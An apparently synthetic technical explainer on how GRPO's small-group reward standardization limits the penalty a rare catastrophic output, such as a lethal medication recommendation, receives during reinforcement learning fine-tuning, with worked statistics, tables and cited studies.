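# How small-group reward statistics treat rare catastrophic outputs in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

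## How group-based fine-tuning turns rewards into updates

Many language models undergo reinforcement learning fine-tuning late in training. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring system gives each answer a number called a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this process to improve mathematics, programming, tool use and compliance with safety rules. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and measures each answer's reward relative to the mean and standard deviation of that small group's rewards.

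A model might answer a question about medication sensibly almost every time but recommend a lethal dose once in ten thousand attempts. A developer who can recognize the lethal answer can attach an enormous penalty to it, but how strongly GRPO discourages that answer depends on whether it appears in the group and on the other answers there. Most measurements of GRPO come from mathematics, forecasting and control tasks, so much of what we can conclude about rare harm rests on algebra rather than experiments with harmful outputs.

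### From a score to a push on probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for a given prompt $x$, the model defines a probability distribution over answers $y$. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

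Training aims to raise the expected reward. The scoring system may be a unit test or another language model, and nobody can differentiate through a unit test, but the policy gradient needs no such derivative:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of answer $y$ fastest. Each sampled answer contributes this gradient multiplied by its reward $R$, so a positive reward pushes the answer's probability up and a negative reward pushes it down. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this rule, known as REINFORCE, to a paper by Williams on "connectionist" reinforcement learning.

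The rule is very noisy when used with raw rewards. Suppose answers to some prompt earn either 100 or 101. Every sampled answer then gets a strong upward push, and the better ones get a push only one percent stronger. Over many thousands of samples, the part of the push that all answers share cancels out, because probabilities must sum to one. With only eight samples it doesn't cancel, so the update depends much more on which answers happened to be sampled than on which ones earned more.

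The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, a number that does not depend on the answer under judgment. With $b=100.5$ the weights become $-0.5$ and $+0.5$. The average gradient stays the same, since

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the prompt's expected reward as the ideal baseline. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this baseline. Training should make an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

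### The group in place of a value model

Nobody knows the expected reward for a prompt, so the training software has to estimate it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network, the value model, to predict it. Shao and colleagues had two complaints about this. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computation. And the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. Their replacement was to sample $G$ answers to the same prompt, collect the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and compute

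$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in answer $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat A_i$. Suppose two answers in a group of eight are correct and earn 1, while the other six are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. The advantages in any group sum to zero.

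That arithmetic and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) both use the population standard deviation, which divides by $G$. Software that divides by $G-1$ gives advantages about 6 percent smaller for a group of eight. Implementations also often add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

Subtracting the group mean is harmless even though the mean includes the reward being judged. Bay and Yearick show that it gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the mean of the *other* answers, which is a proper baseline. For a group of eight, the factor is 7/8, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

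According to *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), dividing by the standard deviation biases the gradient estimate. Some training recipes omit this step, including those in *Olmo 3* (2025) and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). The division puts easy and hard prompts on a common scale, but it also caps every advantage at a value that depends only on the group size.

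Because each reward is compared with the others in its group, a group whose rewards are all equal has zero advantage for every answer and produces no reward-driven update, whether the answers are all excellent or all dangerous. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers this as the reason GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 safety prompts but did learn from a set of 1,000. A harmful request could draw eight refusals, each with the full reward of 1, and that group would contribute nothing to the update. The study did not report how many groups had equal rewards, so the explanation is consistent with the results but not confirmed by measurement.

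### Clipping and the KL term

GRPO places the advantages inside a larger objective, which the training software maximizes:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}.$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current policy divided by that token's probability under the policy that generated the answer.

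**Clipping** removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by the fraction $\varepsilon$ in the direction set by the advantage's sign.

**The KL term** penalizes the policy for diverging from a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The clip limits changes in probability but not the size of the reward, so a penalty of 1,000 enters the advantage calculation in full. The clip matters only when the software takes several steps on the same batch (all the groups sampled for one training update). *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets $\varepsilon=0.2$ and takes four steps per batch for most of its models. With that setting, a token with a negative advantage that starts at probability 0.010 stops receiving downward pressure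 at 0.008, until the next batch. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves that momentum in AdamW, the usual optimizer, can still carry the policy past this boundary. Shao and colleagues took one step per batch, so $\rho$ equals 1 and the clip has no effect.

The KL term deserves a closer look where rare harm is concerned. In the one-step case the gradient weight on each sampled token works out to

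$$\hat A_i+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the token's probabilities under the reference model and the current policy. If training has made a harmful token a hundred times rarer than it is in the reference model, the second part is positive and pushes the token back up. With $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, that push is about $+4$, more than a typical advantage. With $\beta=0.001$ it is about $+0.1$. Recent practice favors the small value or none. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) both use 0.001, while *Magistral* (2025) drops the term altogether.

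### How large the groups are

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, but later training reports mostly use far fewer. NVIDIA's Nemotron models usually use 16. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) both sample 16 answers for each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 answers per batch, and *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) uses groups of 16 with a close relative of GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports groups of 16 for one of its models, with 32 questions per step. Groups of eight are common in research studies, including *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). Bereket and Leskovec used only four answers per group in their experiment with a full language model.

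Safety training uses the same small groups. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists safety among many task types in a single reinforcement learning stage that samples 16 answers per prompt. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) also samples 16 to train a classifier of unsafe requests.

Groups are kept small largely because every extra answer takes computation. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on mathematics. The largest groups gave the lowest test loss for a given number of distinct prompts. For a given amount of computation, small groups did better when that amount was low and large groups did better when it was high. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) held the total number of answers fixed and measured how closely the direction of GRPO's gradient matched that of a much more precise estimate, using cosine similarity, where 1 means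 perfect agreement. At 4,096 answers per batch, groups of 16 scored within 0.015 of the best group size in every setting tested.

That is good evidence that 16 is enough for mathematics problems and simulated control tasks. It is weak evidence that 16 is enough for a one-in-ten-thousand output, because an estimate can point in almost exactly the right direction on average tasks and still contain no information about an event missing from the batch.

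### Rarity, severity and scoring errors

In a simple model of the problem, the prompt is fixed. The policy gives an ordinary answer with probability $1-q$ and a catastrophic answer with probability $q$, the catastrophe rate. The rewards of ordinary answers have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the ordinary spread. A catastrophic answer has reward $m-D$, where $D$ is the penalty.

The expected reward, $m-qD$, depends on a failure's probability $q$ and severity $D$ only through their product. A failure with $q=0.1$ and $D=1$ lowers the expected reward by 0.1, and so does one with $q=0.0001$ and $D=1000$. But the milder failure appears in about one in 10 sampled answers, and the severe one in about one in 10,000. The developer chooses $D$, while $q$ is a property of the policy that the penalty is meant to reduce.

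With a perfect baseline, a catastrophic answer would have the advantage

$$(m-D)-(m-qD)=-(1-q)D,$$

which is very nearly $-D$ when $q$ is small. Doubling the penalty would double the push against the answer each time it appeared. This is the standard against which to compare what GRPO delivers.

Only the size of $D$ relative to $s$ matters. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by ten leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Even for methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation, Fontana and colleagues prove that AdamW's updates don't depend on the overall scale of the rewards if there is no KL term and the optimizer's stability constant is negligible.

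Many reward schemes don't allow a large $D$. A checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one scores a lethal recommendation the same as an arithmetic slip. Graded rewards separate good answers from mediocre ones, but they can have the same limit. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the reward is the fraction of rubric items that a judging model finds satisfied, which cannot fall below zero. To make severe failures score much lower than ordinary ones, a developer has to add a penalty outside the normal range.

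An extreme score can also be wrong. The judging model may give a harmless answer a very low score by mistake, or a program may fail and return its lowest value. Shao and colleagues warned that training algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, and pointed out that even PRM800K, a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning steps, contains roughly 20 percent incorrect labels. Statisticians call such errors contamination. The policy update should give a true catastrophe the full weight of $D$ and ignore a scoring error. But the formula for $\hat A_i$ treats the two cases identically, because each enters it as one very low number among ordinary ones.

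The running example is a group of eight answers to one prompt. Seven are ordinary, with rewards 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their mean of 0.457 and standard deviation of 0.159 can stand in for $m$ and $s$. The eighth is catastrophic, and the developer considers three possible rewards for it.

| Reward of the catastrophic answer | Penalty $D$ | $D$ in units of the ordinary spread $s$ |
|---|---|---|
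| −1 | 1.457 | about 9 |
| −10 | 10.457 | about 66 |
| −1000 | 1000.457 | about 6,300 |

Even the mildest of the three rewards lies far outside the range of the other seven answers' rewards. Changing the reward from −1 to −1000 makes the penalty about 690 times as large, and a policy gradient with $m$ as its baseline would push against the eighth answer about 690 times as hard.

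## How often a small group contains a catastrophic output at all

The running example assumed that one of the eight answers was catastrophic. In training, that answer has to turn up by chance. If the policy draws its answers independently, each one is ordinary with probability $1-q$, and all $G$ are ordinary with probability $(1-q)^G$. The chance that a group contains at least one catastrophic answer is therefore

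$$1-(1-q)^G.$$

For small $q$ this is roughly $Gq$, so doubling the group size nearly doubles the chance.

| Catastrophe rate $q$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.80% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.080% | 0.16% | 0.64% |

The model answers the medication question with a lethal recommendation once in ten thousand attempts, so a group of 16 answers would contain no lethal recommendation 99.84 percent of the time. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 answers per question, and a group of that size would still contain none more than 99 percent of the time. A group would need about 6,900 answers to have an even chance of containing at least one.

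When a small group contains a catastrophic answer, it nearly always contains only one. If each of $G$ answers is independently catastrophic with probability $q$, the probability of exactly one is $Gq(1-q)^{G-1}$. At $q=0.001$ and $G=8$, 99.65 percent of the groups with any catastrophic answers have exactly one. Multiple catastrophic answers become common only when the group is large and the failure is less rare. At $q=0.01$ and $G=64$, 28 percent of the affected groups contain two or more.

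A whole batch is more likely than a single group to contain a catastrophic answer. If the probability $q$ of a catastrophic answer is the same for every prompt, a batch of 2,048 answers, the size used in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, contains $2048q$ of them on average. That is about 20 at $q=0.01$, two at $q=0.001$ and 0.2 at $q=0.0001$. At the lowest rate, about four batches out of five contain none. Dividing the same 2,048 answers into larger groups means each catastrophic answer is compared with more ordinary ones, but it doesn't change these averages, which depend only on $q$ and the total number of answers.

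Most prompts cannot draw a lethal recommendation, so the real count will be lower. If one prompt per batch can, and training lasts 500 batches with groups of 16, the policy writes 8,000 answers to such prompts. At $q=0.0001$, there is a 45 percent chance that none of them is catastrophic. If training cuts the catastrophe rate to a tenth, the next example takes ten times as long to appear. A policy gradient with a perfect baseline compensates for the longer wait with an update proportional to $D$, but GRPO cannot because it caps advantages.

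### What a clean group proves

Eight ordinary answers in a row are weak evidence of safety. Statisticians express how weak with an upper confidence limit: the largest $q$ at which $n$ clean answers would still occur 5 percent of the time. Solving $(1-q)^n=0.05$ gives

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which is 31 percent for $n=8$. In other words, a policy that recommended a lethal dose in 31 percent of its answers would still produce a clean group of eight about once in twenty tries.

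The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the same calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$, and $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$ when $q$ is small, so the limit is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. They recommended it for more than 30 cases, and with only eight it overestimates the limit.

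| Clean answers $n$ | Exact 95% upper limit on $q$ | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| 2,048 | 0.146% | 0.146% |

The last row describes a clean batch, and its limit applies to the average rate across all 128 prompts in that batch. A single dangerous prompt has only 16 answers, so its limit is 17 percent. Showing that the rate on one prompt is below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 clean answers, or nearly 1,900 groups of 16, all from the same policy, but training changes the policy after every batch.

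The 31 percent limit is a pessimistic figure and doesn't mean the rate is likely to be that high. It is also a poor input to further calculations, because the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such probabilities, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend starting from what one already knows about the event, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can conflict. For example, after eight clean answers, starting with every value of $q$ equally likely gives a 95 percent limit of 28 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 21 percent.

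A group with no catastrophic outputs barely changes an estimate based on many earlier attempts. A developer who had seen one lethal answer in 10,000 attempts would revise the estimate to one in 10,008 after a group of eight without one.

### Clean groups and the filters that discard them

GRPO computes advantages only from the rewards in the current group and does not estimate $q$. The penalty $D$ affects the advantages only when the group contains a catastrophic answer. In a group without one, the advantages are the same whether the developer sets $D$ to 1 or to 1,000.

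The probability of a lethal answer can still change in such an update, but the penalty has no influence on the change. The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable score for each complete answer, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. For an answer $y$ outside the group, the gradient with respect to its score is

$$-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i=0,$$

because the advantages in a group sum to zero. The answer's probability moves only because the sampled answers' scores have moved and all the probabilities must sum to one. Every answer outside the group, lethal or harmless, grows or shrinks by the same factor. A language model shares its parameters across answers, so reinforcing a careful reply about dosage may also make a lethal one less likely. It may also do the opposite if the two replies have much of their wording in common.

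When the ordinary answers all earn the same reward, a clean group is unanimous, so its advantages are all zero. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick give the probability of a unanimous group as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer and $G$ is the group size. They applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with solve rates from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. On average, 44 percent of groups would be unanimous at $G=8$ and 17 percent at $G=64$. The model had solved 11.2 percent of the problems either every time or never, and larger groups could not help with those.

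Many developers discard these unanimous groups. The best-known filter is dynamic sampling, part of a GRPO variant called DAPO. It samples more prompts than it needs, drops the unanimous groups and trains on the rest. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, uses a version of this method. For each place in the batch, it draws 12 candidate prompts, samples 16 answers to each, and keeps a group only if the standard deviation of its rewards is at least $10^{-6}$. If too few groups pass, the remaining places stay empty. In a simulated run by Bay and Yearick, resampling unanimous groups gave the fastest learning but took 3.5 times as much sampling.

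A filter that discards groups with equal rewards keeps a group with 15 perfect answers and one lethal answer, because its rewards differ. The discarded groups would have contributed no reward-driven gradient, and the extra sampling puts more catastrophes into each update. The gain is small in absolute terms. On safety prompts where every ordinary answer earns 1 and $q=0.0001$, only 0.16 percent of groups of 16 would pass, and twelvefold oversampling would fill about 2 percent of the places in the batch. In a mixed training set, mathematics and programming prompts would fill the rest.

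The filter becomes dangerous if it uses the wrong reward. *ReToolSQL* checks only whether each query returns the right result. If a developer filtered groups with a check like this but scored harm separately, 16 correct answers would all get the same correctness score even if one were catastrophic. The software would then discard the group, along with the evidence of harm.

Methods that predict which prompts are worth sampling pose a larger problem. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes dynamic sampling for spending compute on complete answers that turn out to be useless. Its own method first estimates each prompt's difficulty and keeps the prompts with intermediate predicted success. The paper also describes an earlier approach that periodically tests the current policy on the training set and removes both trivial and intractable prompts. *Where Groups Split* (2026)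 predicts which prompts will produce mixed groups, and using these predictions improved GRPO on mathematics and logic for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

A prompt that produces one lethal answer in a thousand can look solved. Sixteen test answers would all be clean 98.4 percent of the time, and a pruning rule would then remove the prompt as trivial. The policy would never answer it again in training, so no penalty, however large, would be applied to the lethal answer. This conclusion comes from arithmetic rather than measurement, since these methods were built for reasoning tasks. A developer could exempt safety prompts from pruning, but would then have to sample thousands of groups that produce no update.

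### The bias among groups that update

Discarding or ignoring unanimous groups also has a subtler statistical effect. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, analyzed it for rewards of 0 and 1, using the version of the advantage that subtracts the group mean $\hat p$ and skips the division by the standard deviation. The true advantage of an answer with reward $r$ is $r-p$, while the estimate is $r-\hat p$. Over all groups, $\hat p$ equals $p$ on average, so the estimate is unbiased. But the groups that update the policy are a selected sample, and among them the average is

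$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p\mid\text{mixed group}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

On an easy prompt, with $p$ above one half, the average baseline over the remaining groups is less than $p$, because selection removes many perfect groups and few groups that failed completely. A baseline that is too low makes a wrong answer look less bad than it is. The theorem and its corollary imply that rare failures on easy prompts receive too little penalty and rare successes on hard prompts receive too little credit.

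The shortfall is modest, however. For a wrong answer in a mixed group, Yang, Chen and colleagues give the expected advantage as

$$-\frac{(G-1)\,p}{G\,\big[1-(1-p)^{G-1}\big]}.$$

With $G=8$ and failures very rare, this is $-7/8$, against a true value of nearly $-1$. Selection has almost no effect on this number, because a lone failure always makes its group mixed and so the filter never removes it. The factor of 7/8 comes from including the answer being judged in the group mean, and it is harmless.

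Failing to sample a catastrophic output therefore matters far more than underpenalizing one. In the 500-batch run above, the policy had a 45 percent chance of receiving no penalty for its lethal answers, which is a much larger problem than a 12.5 percent reduction in the penalty. The comparison is less clear-cut once GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Yang, Chen and colleagues show that the bias survives this division. By symmetry with their result for rare successes, the gap for a rare failure then grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero.

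Their experiments concern much more common failures. They took 50 problems from each of two mathematics datasets on which Qwen3-4B-Base had got exactly one of eight attempts wrong, then sampled 128 answers to each problem. On 12 problems from one dataset and 21 from the other, fewer than 16 of the 128 answers were wrong, so the first eight attempts had overstated the failure rate. On the remaining 67 problems, the model failed at least one time in eight.

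The same study corrects the bias by reweighting advantages based on how the group's success rate compares with a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy. With this correction, Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5 to 48.7 percent. When one of eight outputs fails and overall accuracy is 50 percent, the method multiplies the penalty by $e^{0.375}$, or about 1.45, before a constant scaling factor. Rare harm warrants a larger penalty, but the correction has no effect on a group with no failure.

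### Updates that miss rare answers

A group can also produce a perfectly ordinary update and still miss the answers that matter. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens to rare correct solutions. Let $\tau$ be the probability that an answer belongs to some rare set of correct ones. The group must contain none of them, which has probability $(1-\tau)^G$. From this they subtract the two ways in which such a group could be unanimous:

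$$(1-\tau)^G-(p-\tau)^G-(1-p)^G.$$

The probability that a group changes the policy without containing the rare solution first rises and then falls with group size. With $p=0.5$ and $\tau=0.01$, it is 49 percent for groups of two, 92 percent for groups of eight, 53 percent for groups of 64 and 8 percent for groups of 256. In very small groups, all the rewards are often the same, which leaves the policy unchanged, while very large groups usually contain the rare solution. Common group sizes lie in between, where the policy keeps changing based on groups that lack the rare solution.

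The group-size experiments with Qwen2.5-7B fit this pattern. Plyusov and colleagues measured the model's chance of solving a mathematics problem in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts. The second measurement depends on the model's rarer solutions.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, $G=2$ | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, $G=8$ | 37.3% | 64.1% |
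| GRPO, $G=32$ | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, $G=8$ | 38.6% | 70.3% |

The last row shows their remedy, which multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, usually with $\gamma=0.5$. This gives less weight to groups that mostly succeed, and training reinforces common solutions less. At $G=8$, the change recovered most of the 256-attempt performance that GRPO had lost relative to $G=2$.

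The probability formula carries over to harm exactly. Counting catastrophic answers as a rare subset of the wrong ones, the chance that a group updates the policy without containing any is

$$(1-q)^G-p^G-(1-p-q)^G.$$

With $p=0.5$, $q=0.001$ and $G=8$, it is 98.4 percent.

F-GRPO's remedy does not work for rare catastrophic outputs. A group with seven good answers and one lethal answer has a success rate of 7/8, so F-GRPO would multiply its advantages by $(1/8)^{0.5}$, about 0.35. This would weaken the rare update that contains information about the lethal answer.

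A more hopeful reading of the table is that if training with groups of eight lowers the probability of correct solutions that the groups rarely contain, it may also lower the probability of rare harmful answers. Plyusov and colleagues did not measure that. Any such benefit would also be accidental, because training would not suppress a lethal answer any faster than a merely unusual one.

### Adding failures on purpose

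If failures seldom appear by chance, a developer can add them to the group. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on about 4,300 problems from the MATH dataset, selected because all eight of the base model's answers were correct. Their method, Negative Rollout, keeps the group at eight but has the model write two of the answers under an added instruction to produce an incorrect solution. With six correct answers and two wrong ones, each correct answer gets an advantage of about $+0.58$ and each wrong one about $-1.73$.

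The method raised average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following above those of ordinary GRPO on all three models tested: from 28.9 to 31.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 38.7 to 41.2 for Qwen3-4B, and from 25.0 to 25.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also helped with mixed training sets, adding 1.8 points when 40 percent of the data was already-solved problems.

Yang, Wang and colleagues compared three methods of producing failures, plus a control that added imaginary zero rewards to the group's statistics without adding any text. The method used to produce the failures mattered a great deal.

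| Source of the contrast | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two imaginary zero rewards | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Correct solution with its final answer replaced | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Partial solution continued toward a chosen wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Whole solution written to be wrong | 31.5 | 41.2 |

On the larger model, every method except the last did worse than leaving the groups unchanged. Unequal rewards are evidently not enough, and the penalized text must also resemble a real failure from beginning to end.

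Planting a lethal answer would put one in every group, whereas only 0.08 percent of groups of eight would contain one by chance. But the experiments trained only on mathematics problems and did not measure harmful behavior. The comparison above also gives a reason for caution, because a model that obeys an instruction to recommend a lethal dose may write something quite unlike its accidental errors, such as an openly malicious reply when the real failure is a misplaced decimal point. Training would then lower the probability of text that the policy would never have produced. A model with earlier safety training might also refuse to write the answer.

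Planted answers also distort how often the failure seems to occur. Two in a group of eight make a one-in-ten-thousand event look like a one-in-four event. An exact correction would multiply each planted answer's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the original prompt to its probability under the altered one. For a lethal answer, that ratio might be about one in ten thousand. With a fixed baseline, the average push would then be correct, but it would come from many small pushes instead of a rare large one. A developer might prefer to skip the correction and accept the exaggeration for a lethal dose, but for milder failures it could make the policy needlessly cautious.

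## What one catastrophic output does to the mean and standard deviation

The penalty $D$ enters the calculation only when a group contains a lethal answer, either by chance or because a developer planted it. It puts the lethal answer far below the group's mean, but it also inflates the standard deviation by which GRPO divides that distance. When $D$ is large, the two effects nearly cancel, so the lethal answer's advantage stops growing in magnitude. The advantages of the seven ordinary answers also change.

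### The ceiling on a standardized reward

The advantages in any group with unequal rewards obey two constraints. They sum to zero, because GRPO subtracts the mean, and their squares sum to $G$, because it divides by the population standard deviation. Let $a$ be one of the advantages. The other $G-1$ must sum to $-a$, and the smallest sum of squares they can have with that total is $a^2/(G-1)$, which happens when they are all equal. Therefore

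$$a^2+\frac{a^2}{G-1}\le G,\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad |a|\le\sqrt{G-1}.$$

This is Samuelson's inequality, which the economist Paul Samuelson published in "How Deviant Can You Be?" (1968). *Remark On Variance Bounds* (2017) notes that the mathematician Laguerre had already established it in 1880, in a different context.

The sample standard deviation divides by $G-1$, which makes it larger by a factor of $\sqrt{G/(G-1)}$ and lowers the limit to $(G-1)/\sqrt G$. Yang, Wang and colleagues use the sample version in their derivation for planted failures, where a single zero among otherwise perfect rewards reaches this limit exactly.

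| Group size $G$ | Limit, population version | Limit, sample version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.47 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 7.88 |

The $G$ in these formulas is the number of rewards that share a mean and standard deviation, which may differ from the number of answers. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language model agents on simulated household tasks, with four attempts per group. The software treated every step of an attempt as a separate sample, so up to 200 rewards went into the same statistics, and the limit on an advantage's size was about 14 instead of 1.5. Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9 in size, which four rewards cannot produce. An agent that takes one disastrous action in a long task could therefore be penalized more strongly than the group size suggests, provided that the penalty falls on that step alone.

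### How quickly the penalty stops registering

Suppose that one answer in the group is catastrophic and the other $G-1$ have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The group's mean is $m-D/G$, so the catastrophic reward lies $D(G-1)/G$ below it. The group's variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{G-1}{G}\left(s^2+\frac{D^2}{G}\right).$$

The $s^2$ term comes from the differences among the ordinary answers, and the $D^2/G$ term from their distance to the catastrophe. Dividing the shortfall by $\sigma$ gives the advantage of a lone catastrophe:

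$$\hat A_{\text{cat}}=-\,\frac{D\sqrt{(G-1)/G}}{\sqrt{s^2+D^2/G}}.$$

If $D$ is small compared with $s\sqrt G$, the denominator is close to $s$ and the advantage is nearly proportional to the penalty, as it should be. If $D$ is large, $s$ hardly matters, and the $D$ in the numerator cancels the $D$ in the denominator, leaving an advantage of about $-\sqrt{G-1}$.

The two terms under the root are equal when $D=s\sqrt G$, and the advantage is then $1/\sqrt2$, or 71 percent, of its limit. The advantage reaches 89 percent of its limit when the penalty is twice that size and 99 percent when it is seven times that size.

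In the running example, where $s$ is 0.159, the crossover is at a penalty of only 0.45. An eighth answer with a reward of 0 would already be just past it, with an advantage of $-1.89$. At a reward of −1000, the advantage is $-2.65$. The push against a lethal answer is therefore only 40 percent stronger than the push against a useless one, although their rewards differ by 1,000 points.

The crossover grows with $\sqrt G$, so larger groups respond to severity over a somewhat wider range. With 64 answers and the same ordinary spread, the crossover would be at a penalty of 1.27, which is still tiny for a lethal recommendation.

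If all the ordinary answers earn the same reward, $s$ is zero and the catastrophic answer's advantage is exactly $-\sqrt{G-1}$ for every positive $D$. Seven perfect refusals and one lethal answer therefore produce the same advantages as seven perfect refusals and one refusal that lost 0.01 points for clumsy wording. Safety prompts approach this case when the policy already behaves well almost every time, so severity may have no effect on the GRPO advantages for the prompts where it matters most.

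Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, describe the same problem for small positive rewards. They train models to recommend films, books and music using Reddit threads in which several people answered the same request. One possible reward is the fraction of those people who named the recommended title. If only one list in a group scores above zero, it receives the same advantage whether one person in 40 named its title or all 40 did.

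With this fractional reward, training of Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps. Qwen3.5-2B trained normally once the researchers added a control on list length. They regard the fortyfold amplification as a worst case.

Wang's experiment measures the cancellation more directly. Wang gave agents a small extra reward based on how well they predicted what they would observe next, and multiplied it by 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. When all four attempts at a task failed, this extra reward could account for most of the differences in reward within the group, and standardization would then cancel the multiplier.

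The measured advantages reached 7.2 to 9.1 in size, with no trend across the tenfold range. At all three settings, the agents ended up succeeding at no more than 1 percent of the tasks. Wang was studying a bonus that proved far too strong, while a developer trying to penalize a lethal answer has the opposite problem. In both cases, changing the size of the bonus or penalty in the reward function has almost no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

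### What happens to the ordinary answers

The table shows the effect on all eight answers in the running group. The second column gives the standardized rewards of the seven ordinary answers without the catastrophic one, and the other columns include it at each of its three possible rewards.

| Answer's reward | No catastrophe | Catastrophe at −1 | Catastrophe at −10 | Catastrophe at −1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
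| 0.2 | −1.62 | −0.15 | +0.30 | +0.377 |
| 0.3 | −0.99 | +0.05 | +0.33 | +0.377 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | +0.25 | +0.36 | +0.378 |
| 0.5 (two answers) | +0.27 | +0.45 | +0.39 | +0.378 |
| 0.6 | +0.90 | +0.64 | +0.42 | +0.378 |
| 0.7 | +1.53 | +0.84 | +0.45 | +0.379 |
| Catastrophic answer | none | −2.53 | −2.64 | −2.65 |
| Gap between 0.7 and 0.2 | 3.14 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.0015 |

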